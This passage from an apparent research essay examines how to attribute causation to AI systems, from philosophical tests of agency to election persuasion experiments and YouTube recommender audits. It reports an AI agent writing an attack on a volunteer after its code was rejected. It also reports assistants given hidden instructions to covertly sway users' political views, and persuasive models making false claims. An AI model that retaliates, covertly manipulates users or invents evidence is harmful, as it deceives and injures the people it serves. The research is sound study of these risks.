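The 50 people whom the manager would have rejected anyway are a harder case. Removing the system would not have helped them, so the formula shows no effect on any of them. Yet the manager may have rejected them because of their scores. Woodward discusses a similar puzzle in which one gunman shoots and kills the victim, and a second would have fired if the first had not. The victim would still have died without the first shot, but the first gunman plainly killed him. The solution is to hold fixed the fact that the second gunman did not fire, and then vary the first shot.

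For the 50 applicants, the researcher would vary the score while holding fixed that the manager made no independent assessment. If a high score would have got an applicant the job, the low score caused that rejection. That applicant can truthfully say "the score caused my rejection", but not "without the system I would have been hired".

### Finding the description that fits the outcome

"The system" and "the deployer's policy" often describe two causes at work in the same case, and the proportionality test helps to choose between them. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks at all red objects and at nothing else. When it pecks at a crimson target, the crimson colour is enough to make it peck, but red is the better choice of cause because naming crimson suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a scarlet target.

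List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn the idea into two conditions. F makes a difference to G if, in every situation relevantly similar to the actual one:

(i) when F is present, G is present, and

(ii) when F is absent, G is absent.

In their example, any dose of a drug of 150 mg or more cures an illness, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. Describing the cause as "more than 50 mg" fails condition (i), because 100 mg would not have worked. "Exactly 150 mg" fails condition (ii), because 200 mg would have worked too. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

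Suppose the hiring software is version 4 of a vendor's product, trained on the company's past hiring records. Suppose also that any software trained on those records would shut out older applicants, while software trained on job performance would not. "Version 4" fails condition (ii), because a rival product trained on the same records would also have shut them out. "Using scoring software" fails condition (i), because scoring software trained on job performance would not have. "Using software trained on our past hiring" meets both conditions, which points to the employer's policy as the cause. If only version 4 had this effect, the product would be the better answer.

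List and Menzies were writing about minds and brains. A monkey's intention to reach for fruit can correspond to many patterns of firing neurons. They conclude that if the monkey would have reached under any of those patterns, the intention caused the reach and the particular pattern did not. A policy and the software that carries it out are more separate than an intention and its neurons, since the vendor can sell the same program to another company. But the two conditions apply to any rival descriptions.

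Which situations count as relevantly similar depends on what would have taken the software's place, as with Latour's door-closer. If the company would otherwise have bought a rival product trained on the same records, "version 4" is too narrow. If it would otherwise have left managers to decide alone, and they would have hired more older people, "version 4" meets both conditions. A vendor and an employer could agree on all the data and still blame each other because they assume different alternatives.

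Philosophers also disagree about how much to rely on proportionality. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to the account and builds an alternative from Yablo's earlier work. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, argue that specificity is more informative than proportionality about whether higher-level causes are autonomous. Specificity is roughly how closely different values of the cause match different values of the effect. In the hiring example, changing the scores changes who gets a job, so the scores are a more specific cause of that outcome than the quota.

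In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) revised his notion of proportionality in reply to critics, and he treats it as a standard that true causal claims meet to different degrees. His later wording, which Hitchcock quotes in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, favours the description that better avoids falsehoods and omissions. On this milder view, "version 4 shut out older applicants" can be true and still be a worse explanation than one that mentions the hiring records.

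### When a later choice displaces an earlier cause

Lawyers often need to pick one cause from a chain. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later human act that is free, deliberate and informed normally displaces an earlier cause. In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette and sets fire to some bracken. As the flames are dying, a second man, acting independently, pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. The second man caused the forest fire, even though it would not have happened without the cigarette.

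When a manager reads the applications, considers the AI system's scores and rejects someone for reasons of their own, the manager's choice displaces the system as the cause of that rejection. The choice does not displace the system if the employer requires managers to follow the scores, because then it is not free, or if the manager can't tell what a score is based on, because then it is not informed. A manager's signature on a rejection letter doesn't show which of these happened, so a researcher has to find out how people use the scores.

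Persuasion fits the test less neatly. Hart and Honoré distinguished giving someone a reason to act from causing an event, and a chatbot that argues for a candidate gives voters reasons. On their view, the voter still chooses, even if an experiment shows that the chatbot changed how many people chose that candidate.

The test is harder to apply when a machine takes the later step. If an unpaid assistant had written the attack on Shambaugh without instructions, Hart and Honoré's principle would identify the assistant as the cause. To reach the same conclusion about MJ Rathbun, a researcher must already believe that an AI agent can act freely and knowingly. A researcher who doesn't believe this will treat the agent more like the spreading fire and trace the outcome back to the operator. The principle therefore can't establish that an AI system is an actor. It is more useful for deciding when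 the people around a system have taken over as the cause. Experiments are needed to test whether ordinary people reason this way.

### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a computer science paper, defines agents without presupposing free will, roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block water as well as a designed plug, but it is not an agent because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximize profit does meet the definition, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

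Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p and slips to the other side with probability 1 − p. The cheese is on the right with probability q. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the researcher moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the figures switch, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese stays put and the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25. The mouse is an agent because its rule for choosing changes with the consequences of its choices.

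The researcher can also identify the mouse's goal. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop responding to how slippery the floor was. The goal is therefore the cheese, and position matters to the mouse only as a means of getting it. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind correctly identifies decisions and goals if certain assumptions hold. One is that agents always choose the best option available, a demanding assumption for both people and AI systems.

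The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the causal model omits the real goal, whatever leads to that goal will look like the goal itself. For example, a study of a social media feed that measures clicks but not the company's revenue could make clicks look like the system's final goal, and so make the system look more independent of its owner than it is.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding way to recognize agents in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He argued that something has beliefs and desires, in the sense that matters, if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behaviour. By this standard even a thermostat minimally qualifies, since one can predict it by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, although this adds little to knowing how a thermostat works. Kenton and colleagues reach a different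 answer by imagining that somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. An existing thermostat would still switch the device on in a cold room and make the room colder, so they do not count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler.

Dennett's approach requires only a record of behaviour and a good prediction, while the adaptation test requires somebody to change the consequences of the behaviour and observe the result. The difference matters for AI systems that perform well on familiar tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems become more capable, because a system with bad aims may behave helpfully when that serves those aims.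 Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue in *Social Agency for Artifacts* that Dennett's account of recognizing agents relies on unaided common sense, which they think is not equipped to detect agency in sophisticated AI.

### Where the tests lead to different answers

| | Swap the system, keep the instruction | Description that fits best | Can it displace a human cause? | Would it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
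| Thermostat | No change if the new one works; a large change if there is none | The setting on the dial | No | Only together with its designers |
| Feed tuned for engagement | Readers see different posts | The engagement target, if any feed built on it would have the same effect | No, and a reader's free choice may displace it | Yes over repeated training; usually no between rounds |
| Task-performing agent | Another model may take different steps | The instruction for the task, the agent for unrequested steps | Only if its choices count as free and informed | Plausibly, even within one task |

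The feed is the most complicated case because the answer changes with the period under study. Kenton and colleagues point out that a system trained by trial and error usually stops adapting once training ends. If readers began to react differently this afternoon, the ranking formula would stay the same. Repeated training over a year would change it, so a study of a year's exposure should treat the training process as the agent. That process includes the employees who decide what to reward.

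Kenton and colleagues also examine a proposal to make feeds safer by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. This was meant to remove a feed's incentive to change users' opinions. But if the company builds the user model from past clicks, as is common, the way users' opinions respond to posts still affects the predictions, and therefore which posts the feed chooses. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on users. The difference-making test would detect a change in opinion, but not whether the system adapts to how opinions change.

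In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook considers when a system's agency, and not just its presence, explains a harm. Using the example of a video recommender trained to maximize watch time, he sets four conditions. Users must suffer harm by acting against their own considered goals. The system must behave as though it were maximizing something that depends on users acting this way. The harm would have to be smaller or absent if the system lacked its agent-like properties, such as flexibility and learning. It would also have to be smaller or absent if users had recognized the system as agent-like.

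Testing the condition about agent-like properties requires a narrower comparison than removing the recommender. Crook cites a study that found that using recommenders increases excessive viewing, but comparing use with non-use can't separate the effect of learning and flexibility from that of simply having videos suggested. He concedes that the evidence on whether recognition would help is only suggestive.

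Task-performing agents don't fit neatly into a 2022 definition. The underlying model may be fixed after training, but the agent can read about changes in its situation as it works. If it learns that a command now deletes files instead of archiving them, a competent agent will stop using that command to save files. This suggests that it adapts within a single task, which a fixed ranking formula would not do. MJ Rathbun's response to rejection could be this kind of adaptation or an imitation of angry posts in its training data. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing the consequences, for instance by making it clear to the agent that attacks never get code accepted, and seeing whether it still wrote one.

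Researchers can apply these tests without drawing a single line between agents and everything else. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that definitions requiring human-like intentions exclude every AI system, while the broadest ones admit all of them, and proposes degrees in between. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use seven dimensions, including planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities, and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has several. Current AI agents have more, although people still set most of their final goals. For a causal account, the useful question is whether a system's capacities affect the outcome under study. A video feed's inability to form long-term plans may not matter if it only has to choose the next video.

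### Does everything go back to the designers?

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that outsiders set the purposes of AI systems and that design decisions primarily determine the systems' results. Like Casper, Rehak also argues that calling these systems agents draws attention away from the organizations responsible. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the people who make or run it modify it, as they would a tool. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and notes that training and inputs can account for everything a language model does. On this definition, no experiment has yet established that a model is an agent.

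Something can be a cause even if it has causes of its own. People cause things even though their parents shape their character and their employers train them, set their targets and write their scripts. If one salesperson lies to customers and a colleague with the same training and targets does not, an explanation that cites only the employer does not account for the difference. The same reasoning applies when two AI models behave differently under the same instruction.

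Tracing an outcome back to its earliest necessary condition also leads to absurd results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* gives the example of a president killed by an assassin's shot. The death would not have happened if his grandmother had not given birth to his mother, but nobody would call that birth its cause.

List and Menzies discuss a distinction, drawn from the philosopher David Lewis, that helps to show when the designers belong at the centre of the account. A shot fired at point-blank range would kill in almost any circumstances, so the link between shot and death is robust. Lewis contrasts this with a letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job, so another candidate takes a post in a distant city, marries there and has descendants who eventually die. Without the letter, those descendants would never have lived or died, but the link between the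 letter and their deaths would have broken if almost anything along the way had gone differently.

Most systems trained to maximize watch time would try to keep people watching, so a company's decision to reward watch time is a fairly stable cause of that behavior. Rehak's emphasis on design is right in such cases. A developer's choice of training data is a less stable cause of one agent's attack on one volunteer, because the attack also depends on many other conditions.

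Rehak also counts random factors and errors among design decisions, which makes the claim hard to refute because it covers behaviour that nobody decided on. Chai and Railton offer a counterexample to the older idea that systems yield only what people put into them. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, became stronger as its developers removed human input, and it found entirely new moves. The developers chose the learning method and the goal of winning, but explaining a particular move requires referring to what the program learned.

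The comparison with parents and employers has limits. A grown child can reject its upbringing, and an employee can refuse an order and answer for the decision. A developer can retrain or withdraw an AI system, and no system can yet pay compensation with its own money. These differences are good reasons to hold people accountable for what AI systems do, but they do not show that replacing the system would leave the outcome unchanged.

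## Election research: persuasion experiments, a field test and counts of real cases

Election researchers have made the kind of replacement that a difference-making test requires by swapping one model for another, rewriting the instructions and using AI in place of human persuaders. In these experiments, a conversation of about 15 minutes can shift political opinions by several points. Yet researchers who reviewed the known uses of AI in the 2024 elections found little sign that it had decided any of those elections. In most of the experiments, researchers arrange the political conversation, whereas in ordinary life people have to want to have one.

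### Conversations that researchers arranged

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference from 0, strongly for Kamala Harris, to 100, strongly for Donald Trump. Half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them, the other half picked a personal quality in a candidate, and all of them wrote a few sentences about their choice. The study randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that would argue for either Harris or Trump. The chatbot received the participant's rating and comments, the two exchanged three rounds of messages, and the participant rated their preference again.

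People who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked with the pro-Harris one. The chatbots pulled the two groups in opposite directions, so neither group moved that far by itself. The same comparison gave a gap of 10.0 points among 1,530 Canadians, whose chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 points among 2,118 Poles, whose chatbots argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts, on a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, did include a control chatbot. Strong opponents who talked with a chatbot arguing for the proposal finished 14.8 points more favourable than those who talked with the control. That comparison included only 99 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 6 and 24 points.

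The largest shifts were among people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of advertisements that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020.

The researchers told each chatbot which side to take, as a campaign would. In the Canadian case, for example, they told the chatbot to make the participant lean further towards the named candidate, and either to raise their chance of voting or to leave it unchanged. Because the researchers controlled these instructions, they could find out which parts mattered.

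Facts mattered most. When the researchers told the Canadian chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two groups fell from 10.0 points to about 4, and in Poland it fell from 9.9 to about 2. Most of the other advice seems to have added little. For one group of Polish participants, the chatbots' instruction gave the goal and the participant's views but left out the guidance on tone, analogies and evidence. The gap was 1.8 points smaller than with the full instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. A campaign that knows little about persuasion could therefore get most of the effect by stating its goal, because the model supplies the technique.

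The Canadian experiment also used three models, from the GPT, DeepSeek and Llama families. The gap was 0.4 points smaller with DeepSeek than with GPT and 2.4 points smaller with Llama, and neither difference was statistically significant. With only 766 people in the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points, so these results are weak grounds for naming only the instruction in a causal account and leaving the model out.

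Participants' beliefs about the chatbot may also have contributed. The researchers told the Americans that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed only at the end that they had instructed it to persuade. The press release in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which conflicts with the procedure Lin and colleagues describe for the US study. If people are less guarded with an adviser they believe is neutral, some of the American effect came from how the researchers introduced the chatbot, and a campaign that introduced its chatbot honestly would lose that part.

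In the published reviews of Rand and colleagues' paper, which Nature reviewed as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee raised a related worry. The referee found the researchers' carefully crafted instructions "somewhat contrived" compared with what political operatives might do. The referee also noted that the researchers had not measured real behaviour, such as turnout, and asked for experiments that varied the strategy directly. The reviewed manuscript covered only the American and Massachusetts experiments, but the published paper also includes the Canadian and Polish ones, which do vary the strategy.

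### A larger study of instructions and training

A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British participants, enough to detect differences that a study of a few hundred people would miss. Apart from a control group, which had no persuasive conversation, each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

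Some participants only read a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written. In the version of their paper published in Science, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the message moved opinion by 6.1 points and that a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. About two thirds of the effect could therefore be had from text that a campaign could have printed on a leaflet, while the remaining third depended on the model replying to each person.

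The researchers also changed the models themselves. The method that worked best used a second model, trained to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for models whose weights anyone can download. It raised a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger GPT-4o model from August 2024. Making a model ten times larger added about 1.6 points, and giving it information about the participant added 0.4.

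These results complicate the division between developer and deployer. Meta trained Llama, but other people made it strongly persuasive, and because Llama is small, a group without much money could do the same. A researcher who found such a system in a real campaign and named "Llama" as the cause would attribute the effect to the wrong training and possibly to the wrong company.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions. Persuasive models were also less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time when its instruction asked for facts and evidence, and 78 per cent of the time otherwise. To test whether false claims made models more persuasive, the researchers told a large Llama model to use invented information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points,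 but it became no more persuasive. The errors therefore look like a by-product of asking for many claims. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author of this study and of the one by Lin and colleagues, suspects that a model pressed for more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

When a campaign asks a model for evidence and the model invents some of it, the instruction is a cause of the false claims but does not describe them. Researchers therefore have to study the model to explain the claims. Anyone deciding who is responsible can reasonably ask whether the campaign knew that such instructions tend to produce false claims.

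Later work separated the effect of the model from the effect of its instructions more cleanly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned each participant to talk with a model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, and randomly assigned the model one of two instructions. Participants discussed either a $15 minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, and the model always argued against the participant's view. Velez and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than the others. Differences in what customers use each company's models for could not have caused this result, because the researchers set the purpose.

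### Putting AI in the human persuader's place

Campaigns already pay people to persuade, so the practical question is often what changes when AI does it instead. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026 in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, a platform matched each participant with a human or an AI persuader, who argued by text for one of ten British policies. In the comparison condition, participants chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

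| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

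The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The researchers then coached them with a program that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. After the coaching, they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance.

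The researchers then limited the AI to reply lengths and delays similar to those of the coached debaters. The AI normally sent 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely.

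By the proportionality test, "an AI persuader" is too broad a description of what beat the debaters, because a slow AI persuader did not beat them. "A persuader that can put 37 claims into a short conversation" fits better. At present only a machine can write that fast, so a campaign that wants the advantage still has to use AI. But the deployer can remove the advantage by limiting the system's speed and length.

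The comparison did not hold everything else constant. The researchers had instructed the AI to use the facts-and-evidence approach that worked best in 2025, while in 71 per cent of the human conversations the persuader reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts. But the AI's lead did not depend on the approach the human persuaders reported. It was 6.0 points over the conversations that relied less on facts, which were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on them. The slowed-down AI also differed in both speed and length, and participants found it less enjoyable as well as less informative.

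The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The effects on political opinions also faded. Among people recontacted five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

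Replacing people with AI may also change who influences campaigns. A campaign that hires canvassers can find others if some refuse to argue its case. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if rival campaigns all rent the same few systems, power could pass to the companies that build them, which decide which positions a model will argue for. Describing this as "the campaign used AI" would leave those companies out of the causal account.

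### A field test of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject of conversation, either politics or a charity. Velez and colleagues instead studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and the other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to an ordinary version. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

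One group kept the ordinary assistant. A second got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per session. The third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the closing survey. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week but let them choose the topics.

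To make the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations easier to interpret, Velez and colleagues treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote. On that measure, the covert instruction shifted about 1 person in 100 in the intended direction, and the open conversation shifted 21 in 100.

Few conversations on the platform were about economics, although the researchers had chosen a topic that should have come up often. Basic income bears on jobs, money and worries about AI, and few Americans have fixed opinions about it. Economic problems made up 1.8 per cent of conversations and everyday questions about money and work 4.5 per cent, while immigration made up 0.3 per cent and abortion 0.04 per cent. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen an argument about basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested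 economic topics on its home page. By the end of the eight weeks, 60 per cent of the group had seen an argument about basic income, although the chatbot still raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

The topics users chose were therefore one cause of the result, because the hidden instruction could change someone's mind only if that person raised a subject where the chatbot could act on it. Suppose two people use the same assistant with the same instruction. One asks about losing a job to automation and may hear an argument about basic income, while the other asks for recipes and won't hear it. Their questions explain the difference, although neither would hear the argument without the company's instruction.

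A second experiment on the same platform supports this reading. In the third week of the introductory period, the researchers gave some participants an assistant that presented social media positively and others one that presented its good and bad sides, then paid everyone to discuss social media with it. Views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. The initial effect was about five times as large as the covert instruction's later effect on views of basic income. The topics differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a similar kind of instruction had a much larger effect when the researchers chose the subject for the users.

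Missing the message is only part of the explanation, as a rough calculation can show. The figure of 0.034 is an average over everybody in the covert group, including people who never met the argument. Being in that group raised the share of people who met it by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected nobody else, its effect on the people who met it because of their assignment was about

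0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is twice the original figure but a fifth of 0.36. So rarity roughly halves the effect, and something else must explain the remaining fivefold difference.

One possible explanation is the amount of argument. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. A user who asks for help with a household budget gets a passing remark about basic income and then goes back to the budget. Here too the user's purpose limits what the chatbot can do, even after the subject has come up. Another possible explanation is that the effect fades, because the open conversation took place minutes before the final questions and a covert remark could have come weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the argument within a day of the closing survey, the effect of the instruction was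 0.099. That comparison is only suggestive, because the participants' own behaviour determined who was in it.

Hearing the argument more often did not seem to persuade people more. The researchers used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings for persuasion they would provide. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

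Naming only the users would also be a mistake, because the company that designs a platform has some influence over what its users bring up. The news digest and suggested topics nearly doubled the share of people who came across the argument within three weeks. But even with the restrained version of covert persuasion, participants were slightly more likely than the ordinary group to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

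The design could bias the result in either direction. Participants were paid for ten conversations a week, which probably gave the assistant more opportunities to persuade them than normal use would. Other features could have weakened the effect. Opinions of a famous candidate would be harder to change than opinions of an unfamiliar policy. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train it to persuade, which had made models considerably more effective in the British experiments. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material.

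### Counting cases in real elections

Researchers who study actual elections cannot assign people to use a chatbot, so they start from cases that somebody noticed. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed WIRED's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their results as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

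Kapoor and Narayanan found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages at meetings with voters, and software read them out in a copy of his voice. Journalists in Venezuela used AI-generated presenters to avoid retaliation by the government. For each of the other 39 cases, the researchers estimated that producing something similar without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI.

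Their method resembles Latour's thought experiment with the door-closer. By this test, AI made little difference to whether these deceptions could happen, so the explanation has to start with the people who wanted them. For example, before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, a recorded call imitating Joe Biden's voice asked voters not to vote. An impersonator could have made the recording. The US telecommunications regulator fined the person behind the call $6 million.

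Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. People look for information that fits their beliefs and are less sceptical of it, so false stories mostly reach partisans who already agree with them. Producing more false stories does not create more people who want to read them. This would explain why crude fakes do so well. The News Literacy Project, an educational organization, found that manipulated material made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-generated material in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 US election.

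Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence does not show how many votes the cases in their database changed. The database includes only known cases, and they acknowledge that its small size may mean many are missing. The cost of making one item also does not establish what it would cost to make thousands.

The estimate also works less well for conversations. A fake photograph costs the same however many people see it, but human persuaders have to spend time on each voter. At the £30 an hour that the debaters earned as base pay, 10,000 conversations of 14 minutes would cost about £70,000 in wages. A campaign that could not afford this might still afford a chatbot, and without the chatbot those conversations would not happen. The WIRED cases therefore support naming the deceiver for pictures and recordings, but they don't show whether the same holds for chatbots that text voters.

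Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study communication, argued in 2025 that humans mediate whatever effect AI has on elections. The field test of covert persuasion supports this view, since users' interests kept the message from 40 per cent of the people it was aimed at. But AI can still be a cause when its effect depends on people's choices. If AI had no effect of its own because voters have to listen and believe, the same would be true of speeches, newspapers and human canvassers.

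In the last week of September 2026, before the US midterms that November, 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote, according to an Anthropic count cited by Velez and colleagues. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7 per cent of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterms. People who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

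Spending records can show who paid for an AI-made advertisement in the midterms and how much, but not whether it worked. Measuring that would require comparing people who saw it with similar people who saw a conventional advertisement or none. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising in general at less than one percentage point of vote choice. If AI only makes advertisements cheaper, it affects voters through how many more a campaign decides to buy, so the campaign is the obvious actor to name in a causal account.

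### Why AI can persuade people without swinging elections

"AI persuades" is a claim about what happens in a conversation, and "AI did not swing the election" is a claim about a total. The total depends on at least three quantities:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts until election day

Suppose a campaign's chatbot wins over 5 of every 100 voters it talks with, a third of the effect lasts, and the chatbot reaches 2 per cent of the electorate. These figures are invented, though the second is close to what Lin and colleagues found after a month. The campaign would gain 0.02 × 0.05 × ⅓, or about 33 votes in every 100,000. If the chatbot reached 20 per cent of voters, the gain would be about 330. Either number could decide a very close race but would not be noticeable in an ordinary one. A rival campaign with an equally good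 chatbot could cancel out most of this gain.

Experiments with assigned conversations measure well how much a conversation with AI persuades people. They provide little evidence about whether people would choose to have long political conversations with AI, which Hackenburg and colleagues called a critical bottleneck in 2025. They also didn't record how anybody voted. Participants usually heard one side from one chatbot, without the advertisements, relatives and opposing messages that surround a real decision. The donations to Save the Children show that AI can change what people do with a small sum a few minutes after a chat, but not that it can change a vote weeks later.

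The evidence that AI did not swing elections is also incomplete. Nobody can rerun an election without AI, so the claim rests on the absence of visible effects, and small effects are hard to see. The field test of covert persuasion, with 2,566 people in the final comparison, estimated a shift of 1 percentage point in the imaginary vote, with a margin of error from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one. An effect too small for that test to detect could still decide a close election. Databases of deepfakes include only material that somebody saw and reported, whereas a campaign chatbot's messages go to one voter at a time, and only the voter, the campaign and its suppliers can read them.

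## Media research: separating what feeds do from what users and owners do

Election researchers could write a chatbot's instructions and choose who would talk with it, but people who study social media feeds rarely have that control. The feed is already running, a company keeps its workings private, and what it shows reflects years of its users' preferences. Even so, some writers make bold claims about feeds. Costa, for example, suggests in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* that the "most powerful political actor in the room" may be an algorithm.

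Suppose a woman's YouTube homepage is full of hard-right videos. She may have gone looking for them, the ranking system may have pushed them at her, or the company may have set the system to favor something, such as watch time, that these videos happen to supply. These causes also influence one another, because her clicks train the system, its suggestions affect her next clicks, and the company adjusts its targets when it sees how people respond. A list of the videos she watched reflects all three causes and can't show how much each contributed.

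### Bots that copy a person and then stop

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, devised a way to separate the recommender's effect from users' own choices. For their main experiment, they picked 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of nearly 88,000 Americans, collected from October 2021 to December 2022. Thirty-two came from people who watched almost nothing but centrist news. The other 93 came from viewers of far-right channels, who accounted for about 1 per cent of all histories, so an ordinary sample would have included very few of them. For each history the researchers ran four bots, each logged in to a Google account.

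1. All four bots watched the person's first 60 videos in the original order, for a length of time based on how long the person had watched. YouTube then had four accounts with the same past.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three stopped copying the person and followed a rule for 60 videos. One always took the first video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
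3. The researchers gave every video the partisan score of its channel. Zero is average, and higher scores are further to the right.
4. They subtracted one average from the other:

user preference = score of the control bot's videos − score of the rule-following bot's videos

If the control averaged 0.15 and the sidebar bot 0.05, the preference would be 0.10, meaning the person watched videos further to the right than YouTube would have served to an identical account. A negative figure would mean the recommendations were pulling to the right.

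The gap was positive under all three rules. It grew by roughly 0.003 for each far-right video in the first 60, so 20 more such videos would widen it by about 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation of the scores. For centrists the gap was small. It did not grow as the bots went further down the chain of recommendations, and a supplementary experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. In another experiment, a bot with a far-right history switched to a centrist's videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from its sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

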